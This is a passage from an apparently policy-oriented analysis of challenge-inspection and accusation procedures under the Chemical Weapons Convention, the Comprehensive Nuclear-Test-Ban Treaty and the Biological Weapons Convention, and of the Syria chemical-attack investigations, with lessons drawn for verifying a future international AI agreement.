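The Council lacked the votes to block the inspection, and 30 inspectors went in. D.I.R.E. sent nearly all the workers home, supposedly to make the inspectors' job easier. In a research building with 15 rooms, it let the team see only five, chosen at random. If the forbidden work had occupied a single room, the inspectors would have had a two in three chance of missing it. Several of the experts thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five. D.I.R.E. also refused to let the inspectors sample some drums of what looked like chemical waste, and offered waste water instead.

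The inspectors found no banned chemicals but could not resolve every doubt. D.I.R.E. called the inspection frivolous and abusive, and demanded compensation for its expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. The scenario never established whether D.I.R.E. was guilty.

The experts considered an inconclusive result like this quite likely. They reasoned that a real violator would rather be blamed for refusing entry to a building than let inspectors find filled munitions inside. They advised accusers to explain from the start that the purpose was to clarify a concern, and that a failure to find proof would not establish innocence. This advice is sensible for keeping pressure on violators, but it is hard on an innocent state, which could open its factory to foreign inspectors for 84 hours and still not clear its name.

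Britain had already run practice inspections at its own government sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office arms control official, told the workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access if the hosts prepared carefully. He recommended being open wherever there was nothing to protect, because this openness made inspectors more likely to trust the hosts elsewhere. However, inspectors suspected that hosts who seemed too helpful were steering them.

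One British exercise went wrong because of the observer, a representative whom the accuser may send to watch the inspection. The person playing this role was energetic and had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused the hosts of concealing essential information. The hosts had a good reason for the restriction, but it would have made them look guilty to anyone watching the press conference.

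Under the Convention, the accused state can refuse the accuser's observer, but the final report will record the refusal. Unlike the inspectors, an observer works only for the accuser and has no equivalent duty to protect secrets. Article IX allows the accuser to send someone from a third country, but that person would still report to the accuser.

The workshop's participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. Some wanted to lower the political and evidentiary bar, and they discussed whether a state should request an inspection just to test the procedure. But according to the proceedings, an inspection without a real foundation could harm the Convention as much as no inspections at all.

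### Accusations without inspections

In 1992 some people involved with the Convention expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in its early years. No member had made one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so by December 2026. Many members have not made the basic arrangements for an inspection. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had yet to designate a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies inspectors could use.

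Members have accused each other of violations but have not requested inspections. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention. At a members' conference in 2003, it said that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the Convention, including through the U.S. law that implements it. The United States never asked for an inspection to settle the matter.

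Cuba's government was hostile to the United States and accused it of breaking the Convention at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but it didn't ask for an inspection either. Asada thinks it could have. The United States would have been obliged to accept the inspectors, and Cuba, as the host country, would have had to help them.

Governments still accuse each other of using chemical weapons, as Russia and Ukraine have both done during their war. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and urged Sudan to publish its own investigation into reports of chemical attacks there.

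### Why no state has asked

One likely reason is fear of retaliation. If the United States had demanded an inspection in Iran, Iran could have demanded one in the United States. The President would then have had to choose between admitting inspectors to a sensitive site and breaking the Convention by refusing. This explains American caution fairly well, but it is less convincing for Britain, which wanted challenge inspections to become routine yet never requested one.

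Governments also want to protect their intelligence. The Council is supposed to keep information secure, but Tucker expected anything members discussed there to leak. This problem seems manageable, because an accuser can keep its request vague and give the inspectors more detail privately. But if the accuser names one building in a large complex, the other side learns something about what the accuser can see.

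It would be more awkward if the inspection found nothing. The public might take this as proof of innocence, making it harder for the accuser to justify sanctions or force. During the negotiations, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council determine whether a violation had occurred, and the final text only requires the Council to "address" the question. A sincere accuser worried that a clever cheat would escape would behave, as far as outsiders could see, just like a dishonest one worried that an inspection would ruin a useful accusation.

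Requesting an inspection has probably become politically harder over time. No member has ever requested one, so the first request would be a major diplomatic event, which discourages members from making it. Governments also disagree about what the procedure is for. Britain argued that regular use would strengthen deterrence. India replied that entering someone else's house should not be a casual, routine activity, and warned that states could abuse the procedure.

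Several members have resolved concerns through the clarification procedure instead of a challenge inspection. Over the past decade or so, the OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, including missions to investigate chemical attacks. These alternatives help to explain why nobody has requested a challenge inspection recently, but most of the missions came too late to explain why nobody requested one over Iran earlier.

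They also tend to depend on a government's cooperation. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made three technical visits and confirmed that CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, was present on the battlefield. Russia asked for help with its own allegations in July 2025. The OPCW sent it written questions that month and received the answers in mid-September, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In Syria, OPCW staff visited an undeclared military base in January 2026, after postponing the visit in 2025 because the area was unsafe. The OPCW (2026) reports that they arrived 23 days after the new government sent the information they needed. That delay was acceptable with a government that wanted to help, but a hostile one could use the same three weeks to empty the base.

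In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites instead of requesting a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested one. One of the targets was the Barzah research centre, where the two previous OPCW inspections had found no sign of a violation. Greengarden admits that those visits may have missed something, because Syria had 38 days to prepare for the first and the inspectors didn't see every area. A challenge inspection would have been much faster, but it would also have required the three governments to let inspectors test their suspicions about the site.

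Asada and the workshop's participants mostly inferred these motives from outside, and the motives probably differed between countries. Whatever the motives, dishonest accusers are harder to catch because, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that makes a serious charge and then avoids an inspection looks normal rather than suspicious. The abuse review doesn't help, because it only covers governments that formally request an inspection.

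Part of the difficulty is that the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, so a challenge inspection always begins with one government publicly doubting another. In 1989 Britain proposed an additional "ad hoc" inspection that any member could request without alleging a violation, but developing countries thought it was too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. The IAEA adopted a comparable idea for nuclear sites in 1997. Under its Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit places to resolve questions or inconsistencies in a state's reports without anyone accusing the state of cheating. The IAEA's approach looks like a better model for most doubts about data centres, which will often begin with inconsistent figures.

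Asada also suggested, more modestly, that a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could request a challenge inspection of a friendly country over a minor technical question, just to get a first inspection done. Twenty years later, no member seems to have tried this.

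## Nuclear test ban treaty: an inspection needs thirty votes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators borrowed much from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule, so that an inspection needs votes from at least 30 of the 51 council members. This protects an innocent state much better against a hostile accuser, but it also helps a guilty state that has enough allies on the council.

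### A treaty that is not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have all ratified it. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) lists eight that had not yet done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States has accused China of testing secretly, but neither country can demand an inspection of the other because the treaty is not in force.

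The monitoring network already works, however. A preparatory body, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it will become, has built most of a planned 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves and sample the air for radioactive material. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to have a 90% chance of evading the seismic stations. But the network cannot always establish what caused a tremor. Britain has argued that no remote method can prove beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion, so a serious dispute would probably need inspectors.

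### What counts as evidence

Under Article IV of the treaty, which Department of Justice Canada publishes in full, an inspection request must rest on data from the monitoring network, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. The accuser must also have obtained its own information in line with international law, a requirement that Russia understood to rule out espionage.

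In its request, the accuser must state where and when the suspected explosion happened, whether it was probably underground, underwater or in the air, and which area of up to 1,000 square kilometres the inspectors should search. It must also hand over all the data behind its suspicion and report the result of any attempt to clarify the matter, or explain why there was none. The chemical treaty has no comparable standard of evidence.

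These rules make it hard to invent a charge. Every member receives the network's data, so if an accuser cites a tremor, other governments can check whether the ground shook. The accuser could still misrepresent a real earthquake or mining blast as a nuclear test, but it would need one at roughly the right time and place.

This protection also deters some honest accusers, who will stay silent to protect their intelligence. A scientist's account of a secret test could help a government decide where to point its satellites, but it would not be enough to request an inspection. An AI agreement that copied this rule would exclude testimony from insiders, one of the few kinds of evidence that states could start collecting now. The agreement would also lack a shared monitoring network, so most requests would depend on national intelligence that other members couldn't check.

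The treaty's technical staff cannot settle such arguments. They process the data and help members interpret it, but they have no power to state a conclusion about compliance, according to *Article IV*, a US government analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. Each government draws its own conclusion from the facts inspectors report, and no independent panel issues a graded finding.

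### Four days to decide

As under the chemical treaty, asking questions before requesting an inspection is encouraged but optional. A state that receives a direct question must answer within 48 hours.

If the accuser does request an inspection, the Director-General must inform the accused state within six hours and immediately ask it for an explanation. The accused has 72 hours to reply. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the accused gets the question at the six-hour mark and takes the full 72 hours, the Council has 18 hours left to consider the answer.

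Some negotiators wanted the Council to wait for a full technical evaluation of the accused state's reply. Others worried about losing evidence, because aftershocks fade and radioactive gases decay. They compromised by letting the clarification and the Council's deliberations run at the same time. The accused state therefore gets a chance to reply before inspectors set out, and a guilty one cannot delay the Council by refusing to answer.

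Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and a majority of the Council can extend this by up to 70 more. They start with the least intrusive methods and need separate approval from a majority of the Council before they drill for radioactive samples. After 25 days they send a progress report. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes, but after this report it continues unless a majority of the Council, or 26 members, votes to end it.

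### The same request under two voting rules

Say one council member asks to inspect a remote site in another member's territory after a small tremor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* gives the Council 51 seats. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion "without voting", which leaves 49 voters. Suppose 22 of them want the inspection, 15 oppose it and 12 would rather not offend either side.

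Under the test-ban rule, the request is eight votes short, so there is no inspection. Under the chemical treaty's rule, stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, which would be 39 in a council of this size. Only 15 members want to stop this one, so it would go ahead. The table shows the outcomes for other vote splits.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Approving vote (30 to start) | Blocking vote (39 to stop) |
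|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 5 | Inspection | Inspection |
| 22 | 15 | 12 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 2 | 41 | 6 | No inspection | No inspection |

Requiring votes to block an inspection and requiring votes to approve one give the same result only when the Council is close to agreement. Otherwise the outcome depends on which side has to find the votes. Abstentions help the accuser when votes are needed to block an inspection, but help the accused when votes are needed to approve it. Many governments would probably abstain in a dispute between two great powers.

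Requiring a vote to approve an inspection makes missed violations more likely, while requiring a vote to block one makes inspections over false alarms more likely. If ten requests each divided the Council 22 to 15, and three of them concerned real tests, none would be inspected under the approval rule. Seven innocent states would be spared, but all three tests would be missed. Under the blocking rule, all ten inspections would go ahead.

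Which error is worse depends on how much an inspection harms an innocent state. Foreign inspectors searching a desert with radiation detectors are unwelcome, but they learn less than they would in a laboratory full of AI models. That is a reason to prefer requiring a vote to approve AI inspections until managed access improves. But a banned training run might finish while the accuser was still gathering votes.

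Even a well-connected accuser would struggle to get thirty votes. If a Western council member won over the rest of its regional group and every member from Eastern Europe and Latin America, it would have only 25 votes. An agreement between just the United States and China could not use either rule, because there would be no other members to vote.

### When an accuser can lose its rights

The treaty's penalties for bad faith are tougher than the chemical treaty's. The Council can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council. It decides how long the suspensions last, and it doesn't need approval from the full membership.

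The Council can use these penalties only if it refused the inspection, or ended it early, because the request was frivolous or abusive. A request that merely falls short of 30 votes doesn't qualify, since members may have thought it sincere but weak. The treaty sets no special majority for penalties, so the Council's usual two-thirds rule for matters of substance would presumably apply, requiring 34 votes, four more than it takes to approve an inspection.

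This penalty clause does not cover an accuser that wins the vote and gets a complete inspection, even if its charge was a lie. The Council must still consider whether the accuser abused its rights, but any punishment would go through the treaty's general enforcement article, which lets the full membership suspend the rights of a state that has failed to correct a problem after being asked. A false accuser skilled enough to persuade 30 governments therefore has less to fear than a clumsy one.

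Losing the right to request inspections would hurt a large state more than paying costs, and the penalty fits the offence. But suspension could also help a real violator, particularly if the suspended state had the best satellites. In a treaty with wide membership, other members could still make requests, but in a two-party AI agreement, suspending one side would leave nobody able to request inspections of the other.

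### How the negotiators settled on 30

The United States, backed by most Western governments, wanted inspections to proceed unless a majority of the Council objected. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and some non-aligned states feared that rivals would use inspections for harassment or spying, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). They wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council. The United States replied that politicking would delay inspections while evidence disappeared.

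The negotiators also argued about evidence. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means, which only a few countries possessed. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that information gathered this way "could be subjective, selective and unreliable". The United States called the issue a treaty breaker, partly because its military and intelligence agencies might refuse to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable if this evidence were excluded.

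China eventually accepted the evidence rule and focused on how many votes an inspection would need. In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes. China argued that sending inspectors was a matter of substance and should need two-thirds, or 34. Britain, France and Russia would accept three-fifths. The United States held out until August, when China made clear that it would not sign without a change, and the two countries settled on 30. The result looks like a trade in which the United States could use its satellites and China got a higher voting threshold, though the Acronym Institute doesn't describe a formal one. The US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999.

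One discarded idea may be more useful for AI. Australia, building on a French proposal, suggested a different voting rule for each kind of evidence. An inspection request based on the shared network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council voted to stop it, while a request based only on national intelligence would need two-thirds to approve it. An AI agreement could do the same if its members ever shared data from chips or power meters. Accusers would then find it easiest to get an inspection with evidence that every member could check, but they could still get one with secret evidence if it persuaded two-thirds of the council.

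### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators in the failed 1963 talks on underground tests tried to prevent abuse differently, by limiting the number of inspections per year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The Soviets eventually offered three and the Americans came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

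Under a quota, a wasted accusation uses up an inspection that the accuser may need later. Suppose a government detects five suspicious tremors in a year and thinks the chances that they were secret tests are 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Assume that an inspection always exposes a real test. With three inspections, the government would check the three most likely cases and catch one test on average (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2). If it used one of the three to spy on a missile base instead, it would have to skip the 20% case, and its average would fall to 0.8.

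With seven inspections, the government could check all five tremors, catch 1.15 tests on average and still have two visits left for snooping. With three, it would have to ignore two tremors that might have been tests. A quota therefore discourages abuse only if it is small enough to hurt honest accusers too.

Quotas have other weaknesses. If unused inspections expire at the end of the year, a government has little reason not to use its last one on a weak pretext. A violator could set off suspicious but legal explosions to use up its rival's quota. And using up an inspection matters little to an accuser that only wants secrets and never expected to find a violation.

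The 1996 treaty sets no annual quota for inspections, but no state has to accept two at once. Each can last up to 130 days, so there would be time for only two full-length inspections of the same state in a year.

### Rehearsals and the neglected clarification procedure

The CTBTO has put much more work into inspections than into the questions that are supposed to come before them. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned a third in Sri Lanka for 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but later moved it to Namibia. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026) reported that it would run from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Summers, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, describes a plan for about 250 participants and a search area of up to the full 1,000 square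 kilometres.

Exercises like this can show whether the equipment works and whether inspectors can find traces of an explosion, but they are less informative about a hostile accusation. *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) notes that organisers can choose the location of an exercise, which they could not do in a real case. The host has also volunteered, whereas a real accused state might have spent four days trying to stop the inspection.

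The clarification procedure has had far less preparation. Chalmers and Wingo found that a CTBTO working group began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002, shelved them a year later and never resumed the work. Israel, India and Pakistan, which must all ratify the treaty before it can take effect, had wanted clarification to be compulsory before any vote. Members could easily disagree about whether an accuser had made "every effort" to resolve its concern, and an accused state could use that disagreement to persuade undecided governments to abstain.

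Formal questions can also become accusations, because the Council shares them with every member, as happens under the chemical treaty. Chalmers and Wingo describe how 45 members of the chemical treaty formally questioned Russia over the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia dismissed their suspicions, circulated previously confidential correspondence and sent questions of its own. Britain had more success raising its doubts privately in the chemical treaty's early years. Some governments answered in writing or invited British officials to visit a site, and some corrected their declarations.

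Chalmers and Wingo recommend that nuclear-armed states start making voluntary declarations about their test sites and allowing voluntary visits to them before the treaty takes effect. Governments could do something similar with large data centres before they agree on any limit. Inspectors would then have a record of normal activity, which would make it easier to recognise a mistaken accusation.

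## Biological Weapons Convention: accusations without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Its permanent staff is a support unit of four people. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Members have held a formal meeting under Article V only twice, after Cuba accused the United States in 1997 and after Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022. Russia then became the first state to use Article VI. Neither case produced a finding of noncompliance or officially cleared the accused.

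### Two routes for an accusation

Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Later conferences added a formal consultative meeting, which any member can request and must open within 60 days. Members decide by consensus at the meeting, so the accuser and the accused can each block any conclusion. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, recalls the lawyer Jozef Goldblat's 1972 warning that direct consultation is redundant between friendly states and doesn't work between enemies.

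Under Article VI, a state that "finds" another in breach can take its evidence to the Security Council without anyone else confirming the finding first. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council doesn't have to start one, and there is no agreed procedure for how it would work. The drafters planned a companion resolution committing the Council to act on complaints without a veto, but they dropped it.

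The ban is also open to dispute because it depends on purpose. Members may keep dangerous pathogens in types and quantities that suit peaceful work. The same freezer of anthrax could be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. An AI agreement that banned research based on its purpose would have the same problem, which a compute threshold largely avoids.

### Cuba and the crop pest

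On 21 October 1996 a US aircraft built to spray drug crops crossed Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. Cuba reported that the aircraft had released a cloud. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province noticed *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages vegetables, and Cuba's government soon alleged that the aircraft had dropped it. By mid-1997 the pest had infested an estimated 9,000 hectares of crops, according to *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a bulletin from the plant-health organisation EPPO.

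The United States replied in February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used a smoke generator to mark his position. The two governments agreed that the aircraft had released something but disagreed about whether it was smoke or insects. The State Department later called Cuba's charge "deliberate disinformation". In June Cuba disputed the American account of the aircraft in a document it sent to the UN, Rodríguez Parrilla's *Technical considerations regarding the statements by the United States Department of State* (1997).

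Cuba's case rested mainly on timing and place. The 58 days between the flight and the first sighting are consistent with a deliberate release, but *Thrips palmi* had been spreading through the Caribbean since the 1980s and could have reached Cuba on its own.

The United States and others also doubted that the convention covered insects. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an earlier article by Zanders based on the meeting's papers, explains that a British draft of 1969 had mentioned "infestation" but the final treaty did not. The doubters agreed to hear Cuba's complaint without conceding the point, which was a good way to stop an argument about definitions from blocking a hearing.

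About 80 member states met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. Cuba and the United States apparently had only the first day to make their cases. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, the United States objected that it had already explained itself, and the meeting took no action on the request. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some other members thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others considered that holding the meeting was enough to fulfil the duty to consult. On the second view, an accused state could meet its obligation by attending and denying the accusations.

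The members gave themselves another month to send written observations, including from their technical experts, and 12 did. On 15 December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible. Think Global Health points out that the public never saw the statements, evidence or rebuttals, so outsiders could not tell whether most experts had found Cuba's story plausible or absurd.

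### Russia and the laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was funding military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. In a working paper for the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), Russia cited more than 2,000 pages of documents about 46 laboratories. It claimed that the laboratories stored pathogens in types and quantities that peaceful work could not justify.

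Most of the facts Russia cited were true, but they did not support its conclusion. The laboratories and the American funding were real. The United States began paying to secure former Soviet weapons sites in the 1990s, partly so that weapons scientists would not sell their skills elsewhere, and it signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry in 2005. Zanders, who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, says that many of the documents Russia called classified had been on public websites for years. Russia also treated the destruction of pathogens early in the war as a cover-up, but Ukrainian scientists were following World Health Organization advice to destroy them before an attack could release them.

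Russia took the matter to the Security Council three times before sending the United States formal questions on 13 June with a 10-day deadline. The United States replied on time that the attached documents were practically unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine.

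Eighty-nine members took part in the meeting, which opened in late August and was held mainly from 5 to 9 September. The United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations, and 42 other members made national statements. This time the UN published the papers during the meeting. The accused had a much better chance to reply than in 1997, but Russia kept raising new issues after they had answered its original questions. On the first day of the September session, other delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

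On 13 September the State Department declared in Price's *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) that the United States had dispelled the allegations, while Russia's delegation said most of its claims remained unanswered. The final report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) says that members reached no consensus, and it welcomes the efforts of Russia, Ukraine and the United States to clarify their positions. The 1997 report had thanked Cuba and the United States in nearly the same words. A reader of the two reports could not tell that Russia's accusation had persuaded far fewer governments than Russia hoped.

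### The vote in the Security Council

Russia filed its Article VI complaint on 24 October 2022, with a draft resolution to set up a commission of investigation. The commission would have consisted of the Security Council's 15 members, which included Russia and one of the states it accused, the United States, but not the other, Ukraine. It would have had four weeks from the vote, until 30 November, to agree on its mandate, investigate laboratories in a war zone and report its conclusions.

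Only Russia and China voted for the draft in the Council on 2 November, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and all ten non-permanent members abstained. Zanders reports that the ten had agreed in advance to abstain so as not to appear divided. A Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, so their abstentions were enough to defeat the draft however the permanent members voted.

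Several members thought Russia's evidence was too weak to justify an investigation, according to Security Council Report (2022). Some also wanted the draft to define the commission precisely, because the first use of Article VI would set a precedent. Russia reportedly ignored this suggestion. Several of the governments asking for changes had not rejected an investigation outright, so a state that wanted a credible investigation had good reason to accept the suggestion.

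Diplomats still disagree about whether the vote was procedural. If it was, nine members can set up such a commission and no permanent member can veto it, which would expose great powers to accusations made in bad faith. If it was substantive, each of the five permanent members can block an investigation of itself or an ally, even when the accusation is true. The Council's president said only that the draft had failed to get enough votes, which suggests the vote was procedural, but at least one permanent member's lawyers prefer the substantive reading.

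### What the accusers and the accused got

Cuba got a formal hearing and had its complaint put on record, but it won neither an investigation nor compensation. The United States was neither condemned nor cleared. Both then let the matter rest, and Zanders thinks the meeting managed the conflict reasonably well. Farmers Weekly's *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997) announced a dismissal on 28 August 1997, before the outcome was known, although the same article said that governments had yet to comment on the evidence.

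Russia failed to persuade most governments, but it was able to make its accusation in official forums for several months. In May 2022 it cited the laboratories in the Security Council as a justification for the invasion. After the vote, it kept any mention of the meeting or its defeat out of the final document of the treaty's review conference in December. The conference ended without a formal review of how the treaty was working. The convention has no penalty for accusations made in bad faith, so Russia lost only credibility.

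The United States and Ukraine had broad support but no ruling they could cite, and they had to answer a charge that kept changing. An AI agreement could limit such changes by requiring the accuser to submit a fixed list of allegations, with legible evidence, before the accused replies. The accuser could still bring a new charge based on new evidence, but would have to restart the process.

One diplomat told Zanders privately that Russia had no interest in answers and wanted to justify the war and put Ukraine and the United States on the defensive. This anonymous opinion proves little about Russia's motives. Russia's conduct is better evidence, especially its refusal to supply readable documents and its early statement deploring the outcome. A review body could record such acts without guessing what a government believed.

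### Whether experts could have settled the facts

Two fairly ordinary tests might have helped in the Cuban case. Engineers could have checked whether the aircraft's equipment could release live insects or their eggs. If it could not, that would have disproved Cuba's account. Biologists could also have compared the insects' DNA with that of populations elsewhere. A match with neighbouring islands would have suggested natural spread, though somebody could have collected insects there and released them. Cuba's suspicion would have been harder to dismiss if the insects had matched only some distant population.

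Neither government asked for these tests. Cuba could also have requested an investigation by the UN Secretary-General, whose mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons dates from the 1980s. The United States could have invited independent scientists to examine the insects. Perhaps each feared that the findings would not help its case, or perhaps Cuba expected the United States to refuse and the United States did not want to give the charge credibility.

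The Secretary-General's mechanism did not cover Russia's charge, because it applies only to the use of weapons and Russia alleged a programme to develop them. Inspectors would also have arrived too late for much of the evidence, since Russian forces had held some of the laboratories for months and nobody could have guaranteed that the samples and papers were untouched. Entering Ukrainian territory would have required Ukraine's consent. Even reliable samples would not have shown why a laboratory kept them.

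Experts would probably not have changed Russia's position either. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign specialists to examine a US-funded laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had for years accused of weapons work. Russia declined to take part, arguing that such visits had no formal status under the treaty, and continued its accusations.

Undecided governments may listen to experts even when the accuser won't. The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and Zanders believes these statements strongly influenced the members who abstained. The office admitted that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate. Russia's representative replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. He was right, and a technical body with records from regular prewar visits would have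 had a much better answer.

### A new mechanism after 2026

Members spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 they created a working group to try again. By the end of August 2026 the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed text remains provisional until members accept the whole report by consensus. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

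Success there would not create an inspectorate. The main compliance proposal is for the 2027 review conference to set up another working group to develop verification measures. An earlier version of the text, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), would have the new group study ways to look into allegations "rapidly and credibly" and report to the following review conference, expected in 2032. In August 2026, members accepted a Dutch compromise on some of the topics the new group may discuss, leaving almost the whole list agreed.

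The other proposal is a scientific body to advise members on new technology. It would have a large review group and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts. One of its temporary groups might answer a general question, such as whether a crop sprayer can release live insects, but the body would not judge accusations. Members agree that the experts should act as individuals, but have argued about whether a government may replace its own expert and what should happen to someone who hides a conflict of interest. Some also want the experts to report by consensus, which could let one government's nominee block an unwelcome conclusion.

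States have mostly discussed abuse indirectly. India wants any verification to treat all members equally. The United States proposed confining it to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. The 2025 draft requires investigations to protect national security information and commercial secrets, but its section on verification proposes no penalty for a false accusation. Some delegates complained during the February talks that consensus in effect gives every state a veto, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

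Russia has proposed that members report on military biological laboratories abroad. Other governments have reason to distrust the proposal after 2022, but routine reports would let a state ask about a laboratory without first accusing anyone. Somebody would still need to check the reports. Only 99 of 184 members submitted the existing voluntary declarations in 2022, and the convention has no collective system for analysing them.

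Some delegates have wondered about moving the work to another forum if the December session fails. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigators working under it could examine an allegation like Cuba's, but probably not one like Russia's.

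## Chemical attacks in Syria: graded findings and corroborated evidence

International experts investigated accusations of chemical attacks during Syria's civil war, whereas the biological weapons treaty had left accusations to diplomats. The Syrian government and its opponents accused each other of chemical attacks, and the government and its ally Russia claimed that opposition groups had staged some attacks to get Syria blamed. Since 2014, three bodies have examined these charges and reported how strong their evidence was. Two could also name those responsible. Russia rejected those two bodies' findings against the Syrian government and used its veto to shut one of them down.

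### Three bodies with different powers

The OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014. It determines whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it has no mandate to identify who did.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, or joint mechanism, to identify the people, groups or governments involved in chemical attacks "to the greatest extent feasible". According to the joint mechanism's *First report* (2016), the UN Secretary-General, in coordination with the OPCW's Director-General, appointed a panel of three, from Argentina, Albania and Germany, and the panel recruited its own staff. The joint mechanism could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found a chemical attack at least likely. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls the joint mechanism's power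 to assign responsibility unique among past UN and OPCW investigations of chemical attacks.

The joint mechanism closed in November 2017. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators in Syria, and the Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team for this work. The team started work in June 2019. It takes cases that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed and that the joint mechanism did not resolve.

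None of these bodies could convict anyone or issue a formal finding of noncompliance. The identification team's coordinator said those tasks belonged to courts and the OPCW's governing bodies (OPCW, 2023). The team's first case concerned three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. After the team blamed Syria, the OPCW's Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites where it had made and stored the ones it used, according to HSToday. The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at two airbases. Syria missed the deadline, which led to its suspension in 2021.

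### How the joint mechanism graded its evidence

The joint mechanism's panel published its scale for grading evidence in February 2016, before it had judged any incident, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the grades to fit the results. "Overwhelming" meant highly convincing evidence, and "substantial" meant very solid evidence. "Sufficient" meant credible and reliable evidence, enough for a finding that a party was involved. The panel would report anything weaker as insufficient.

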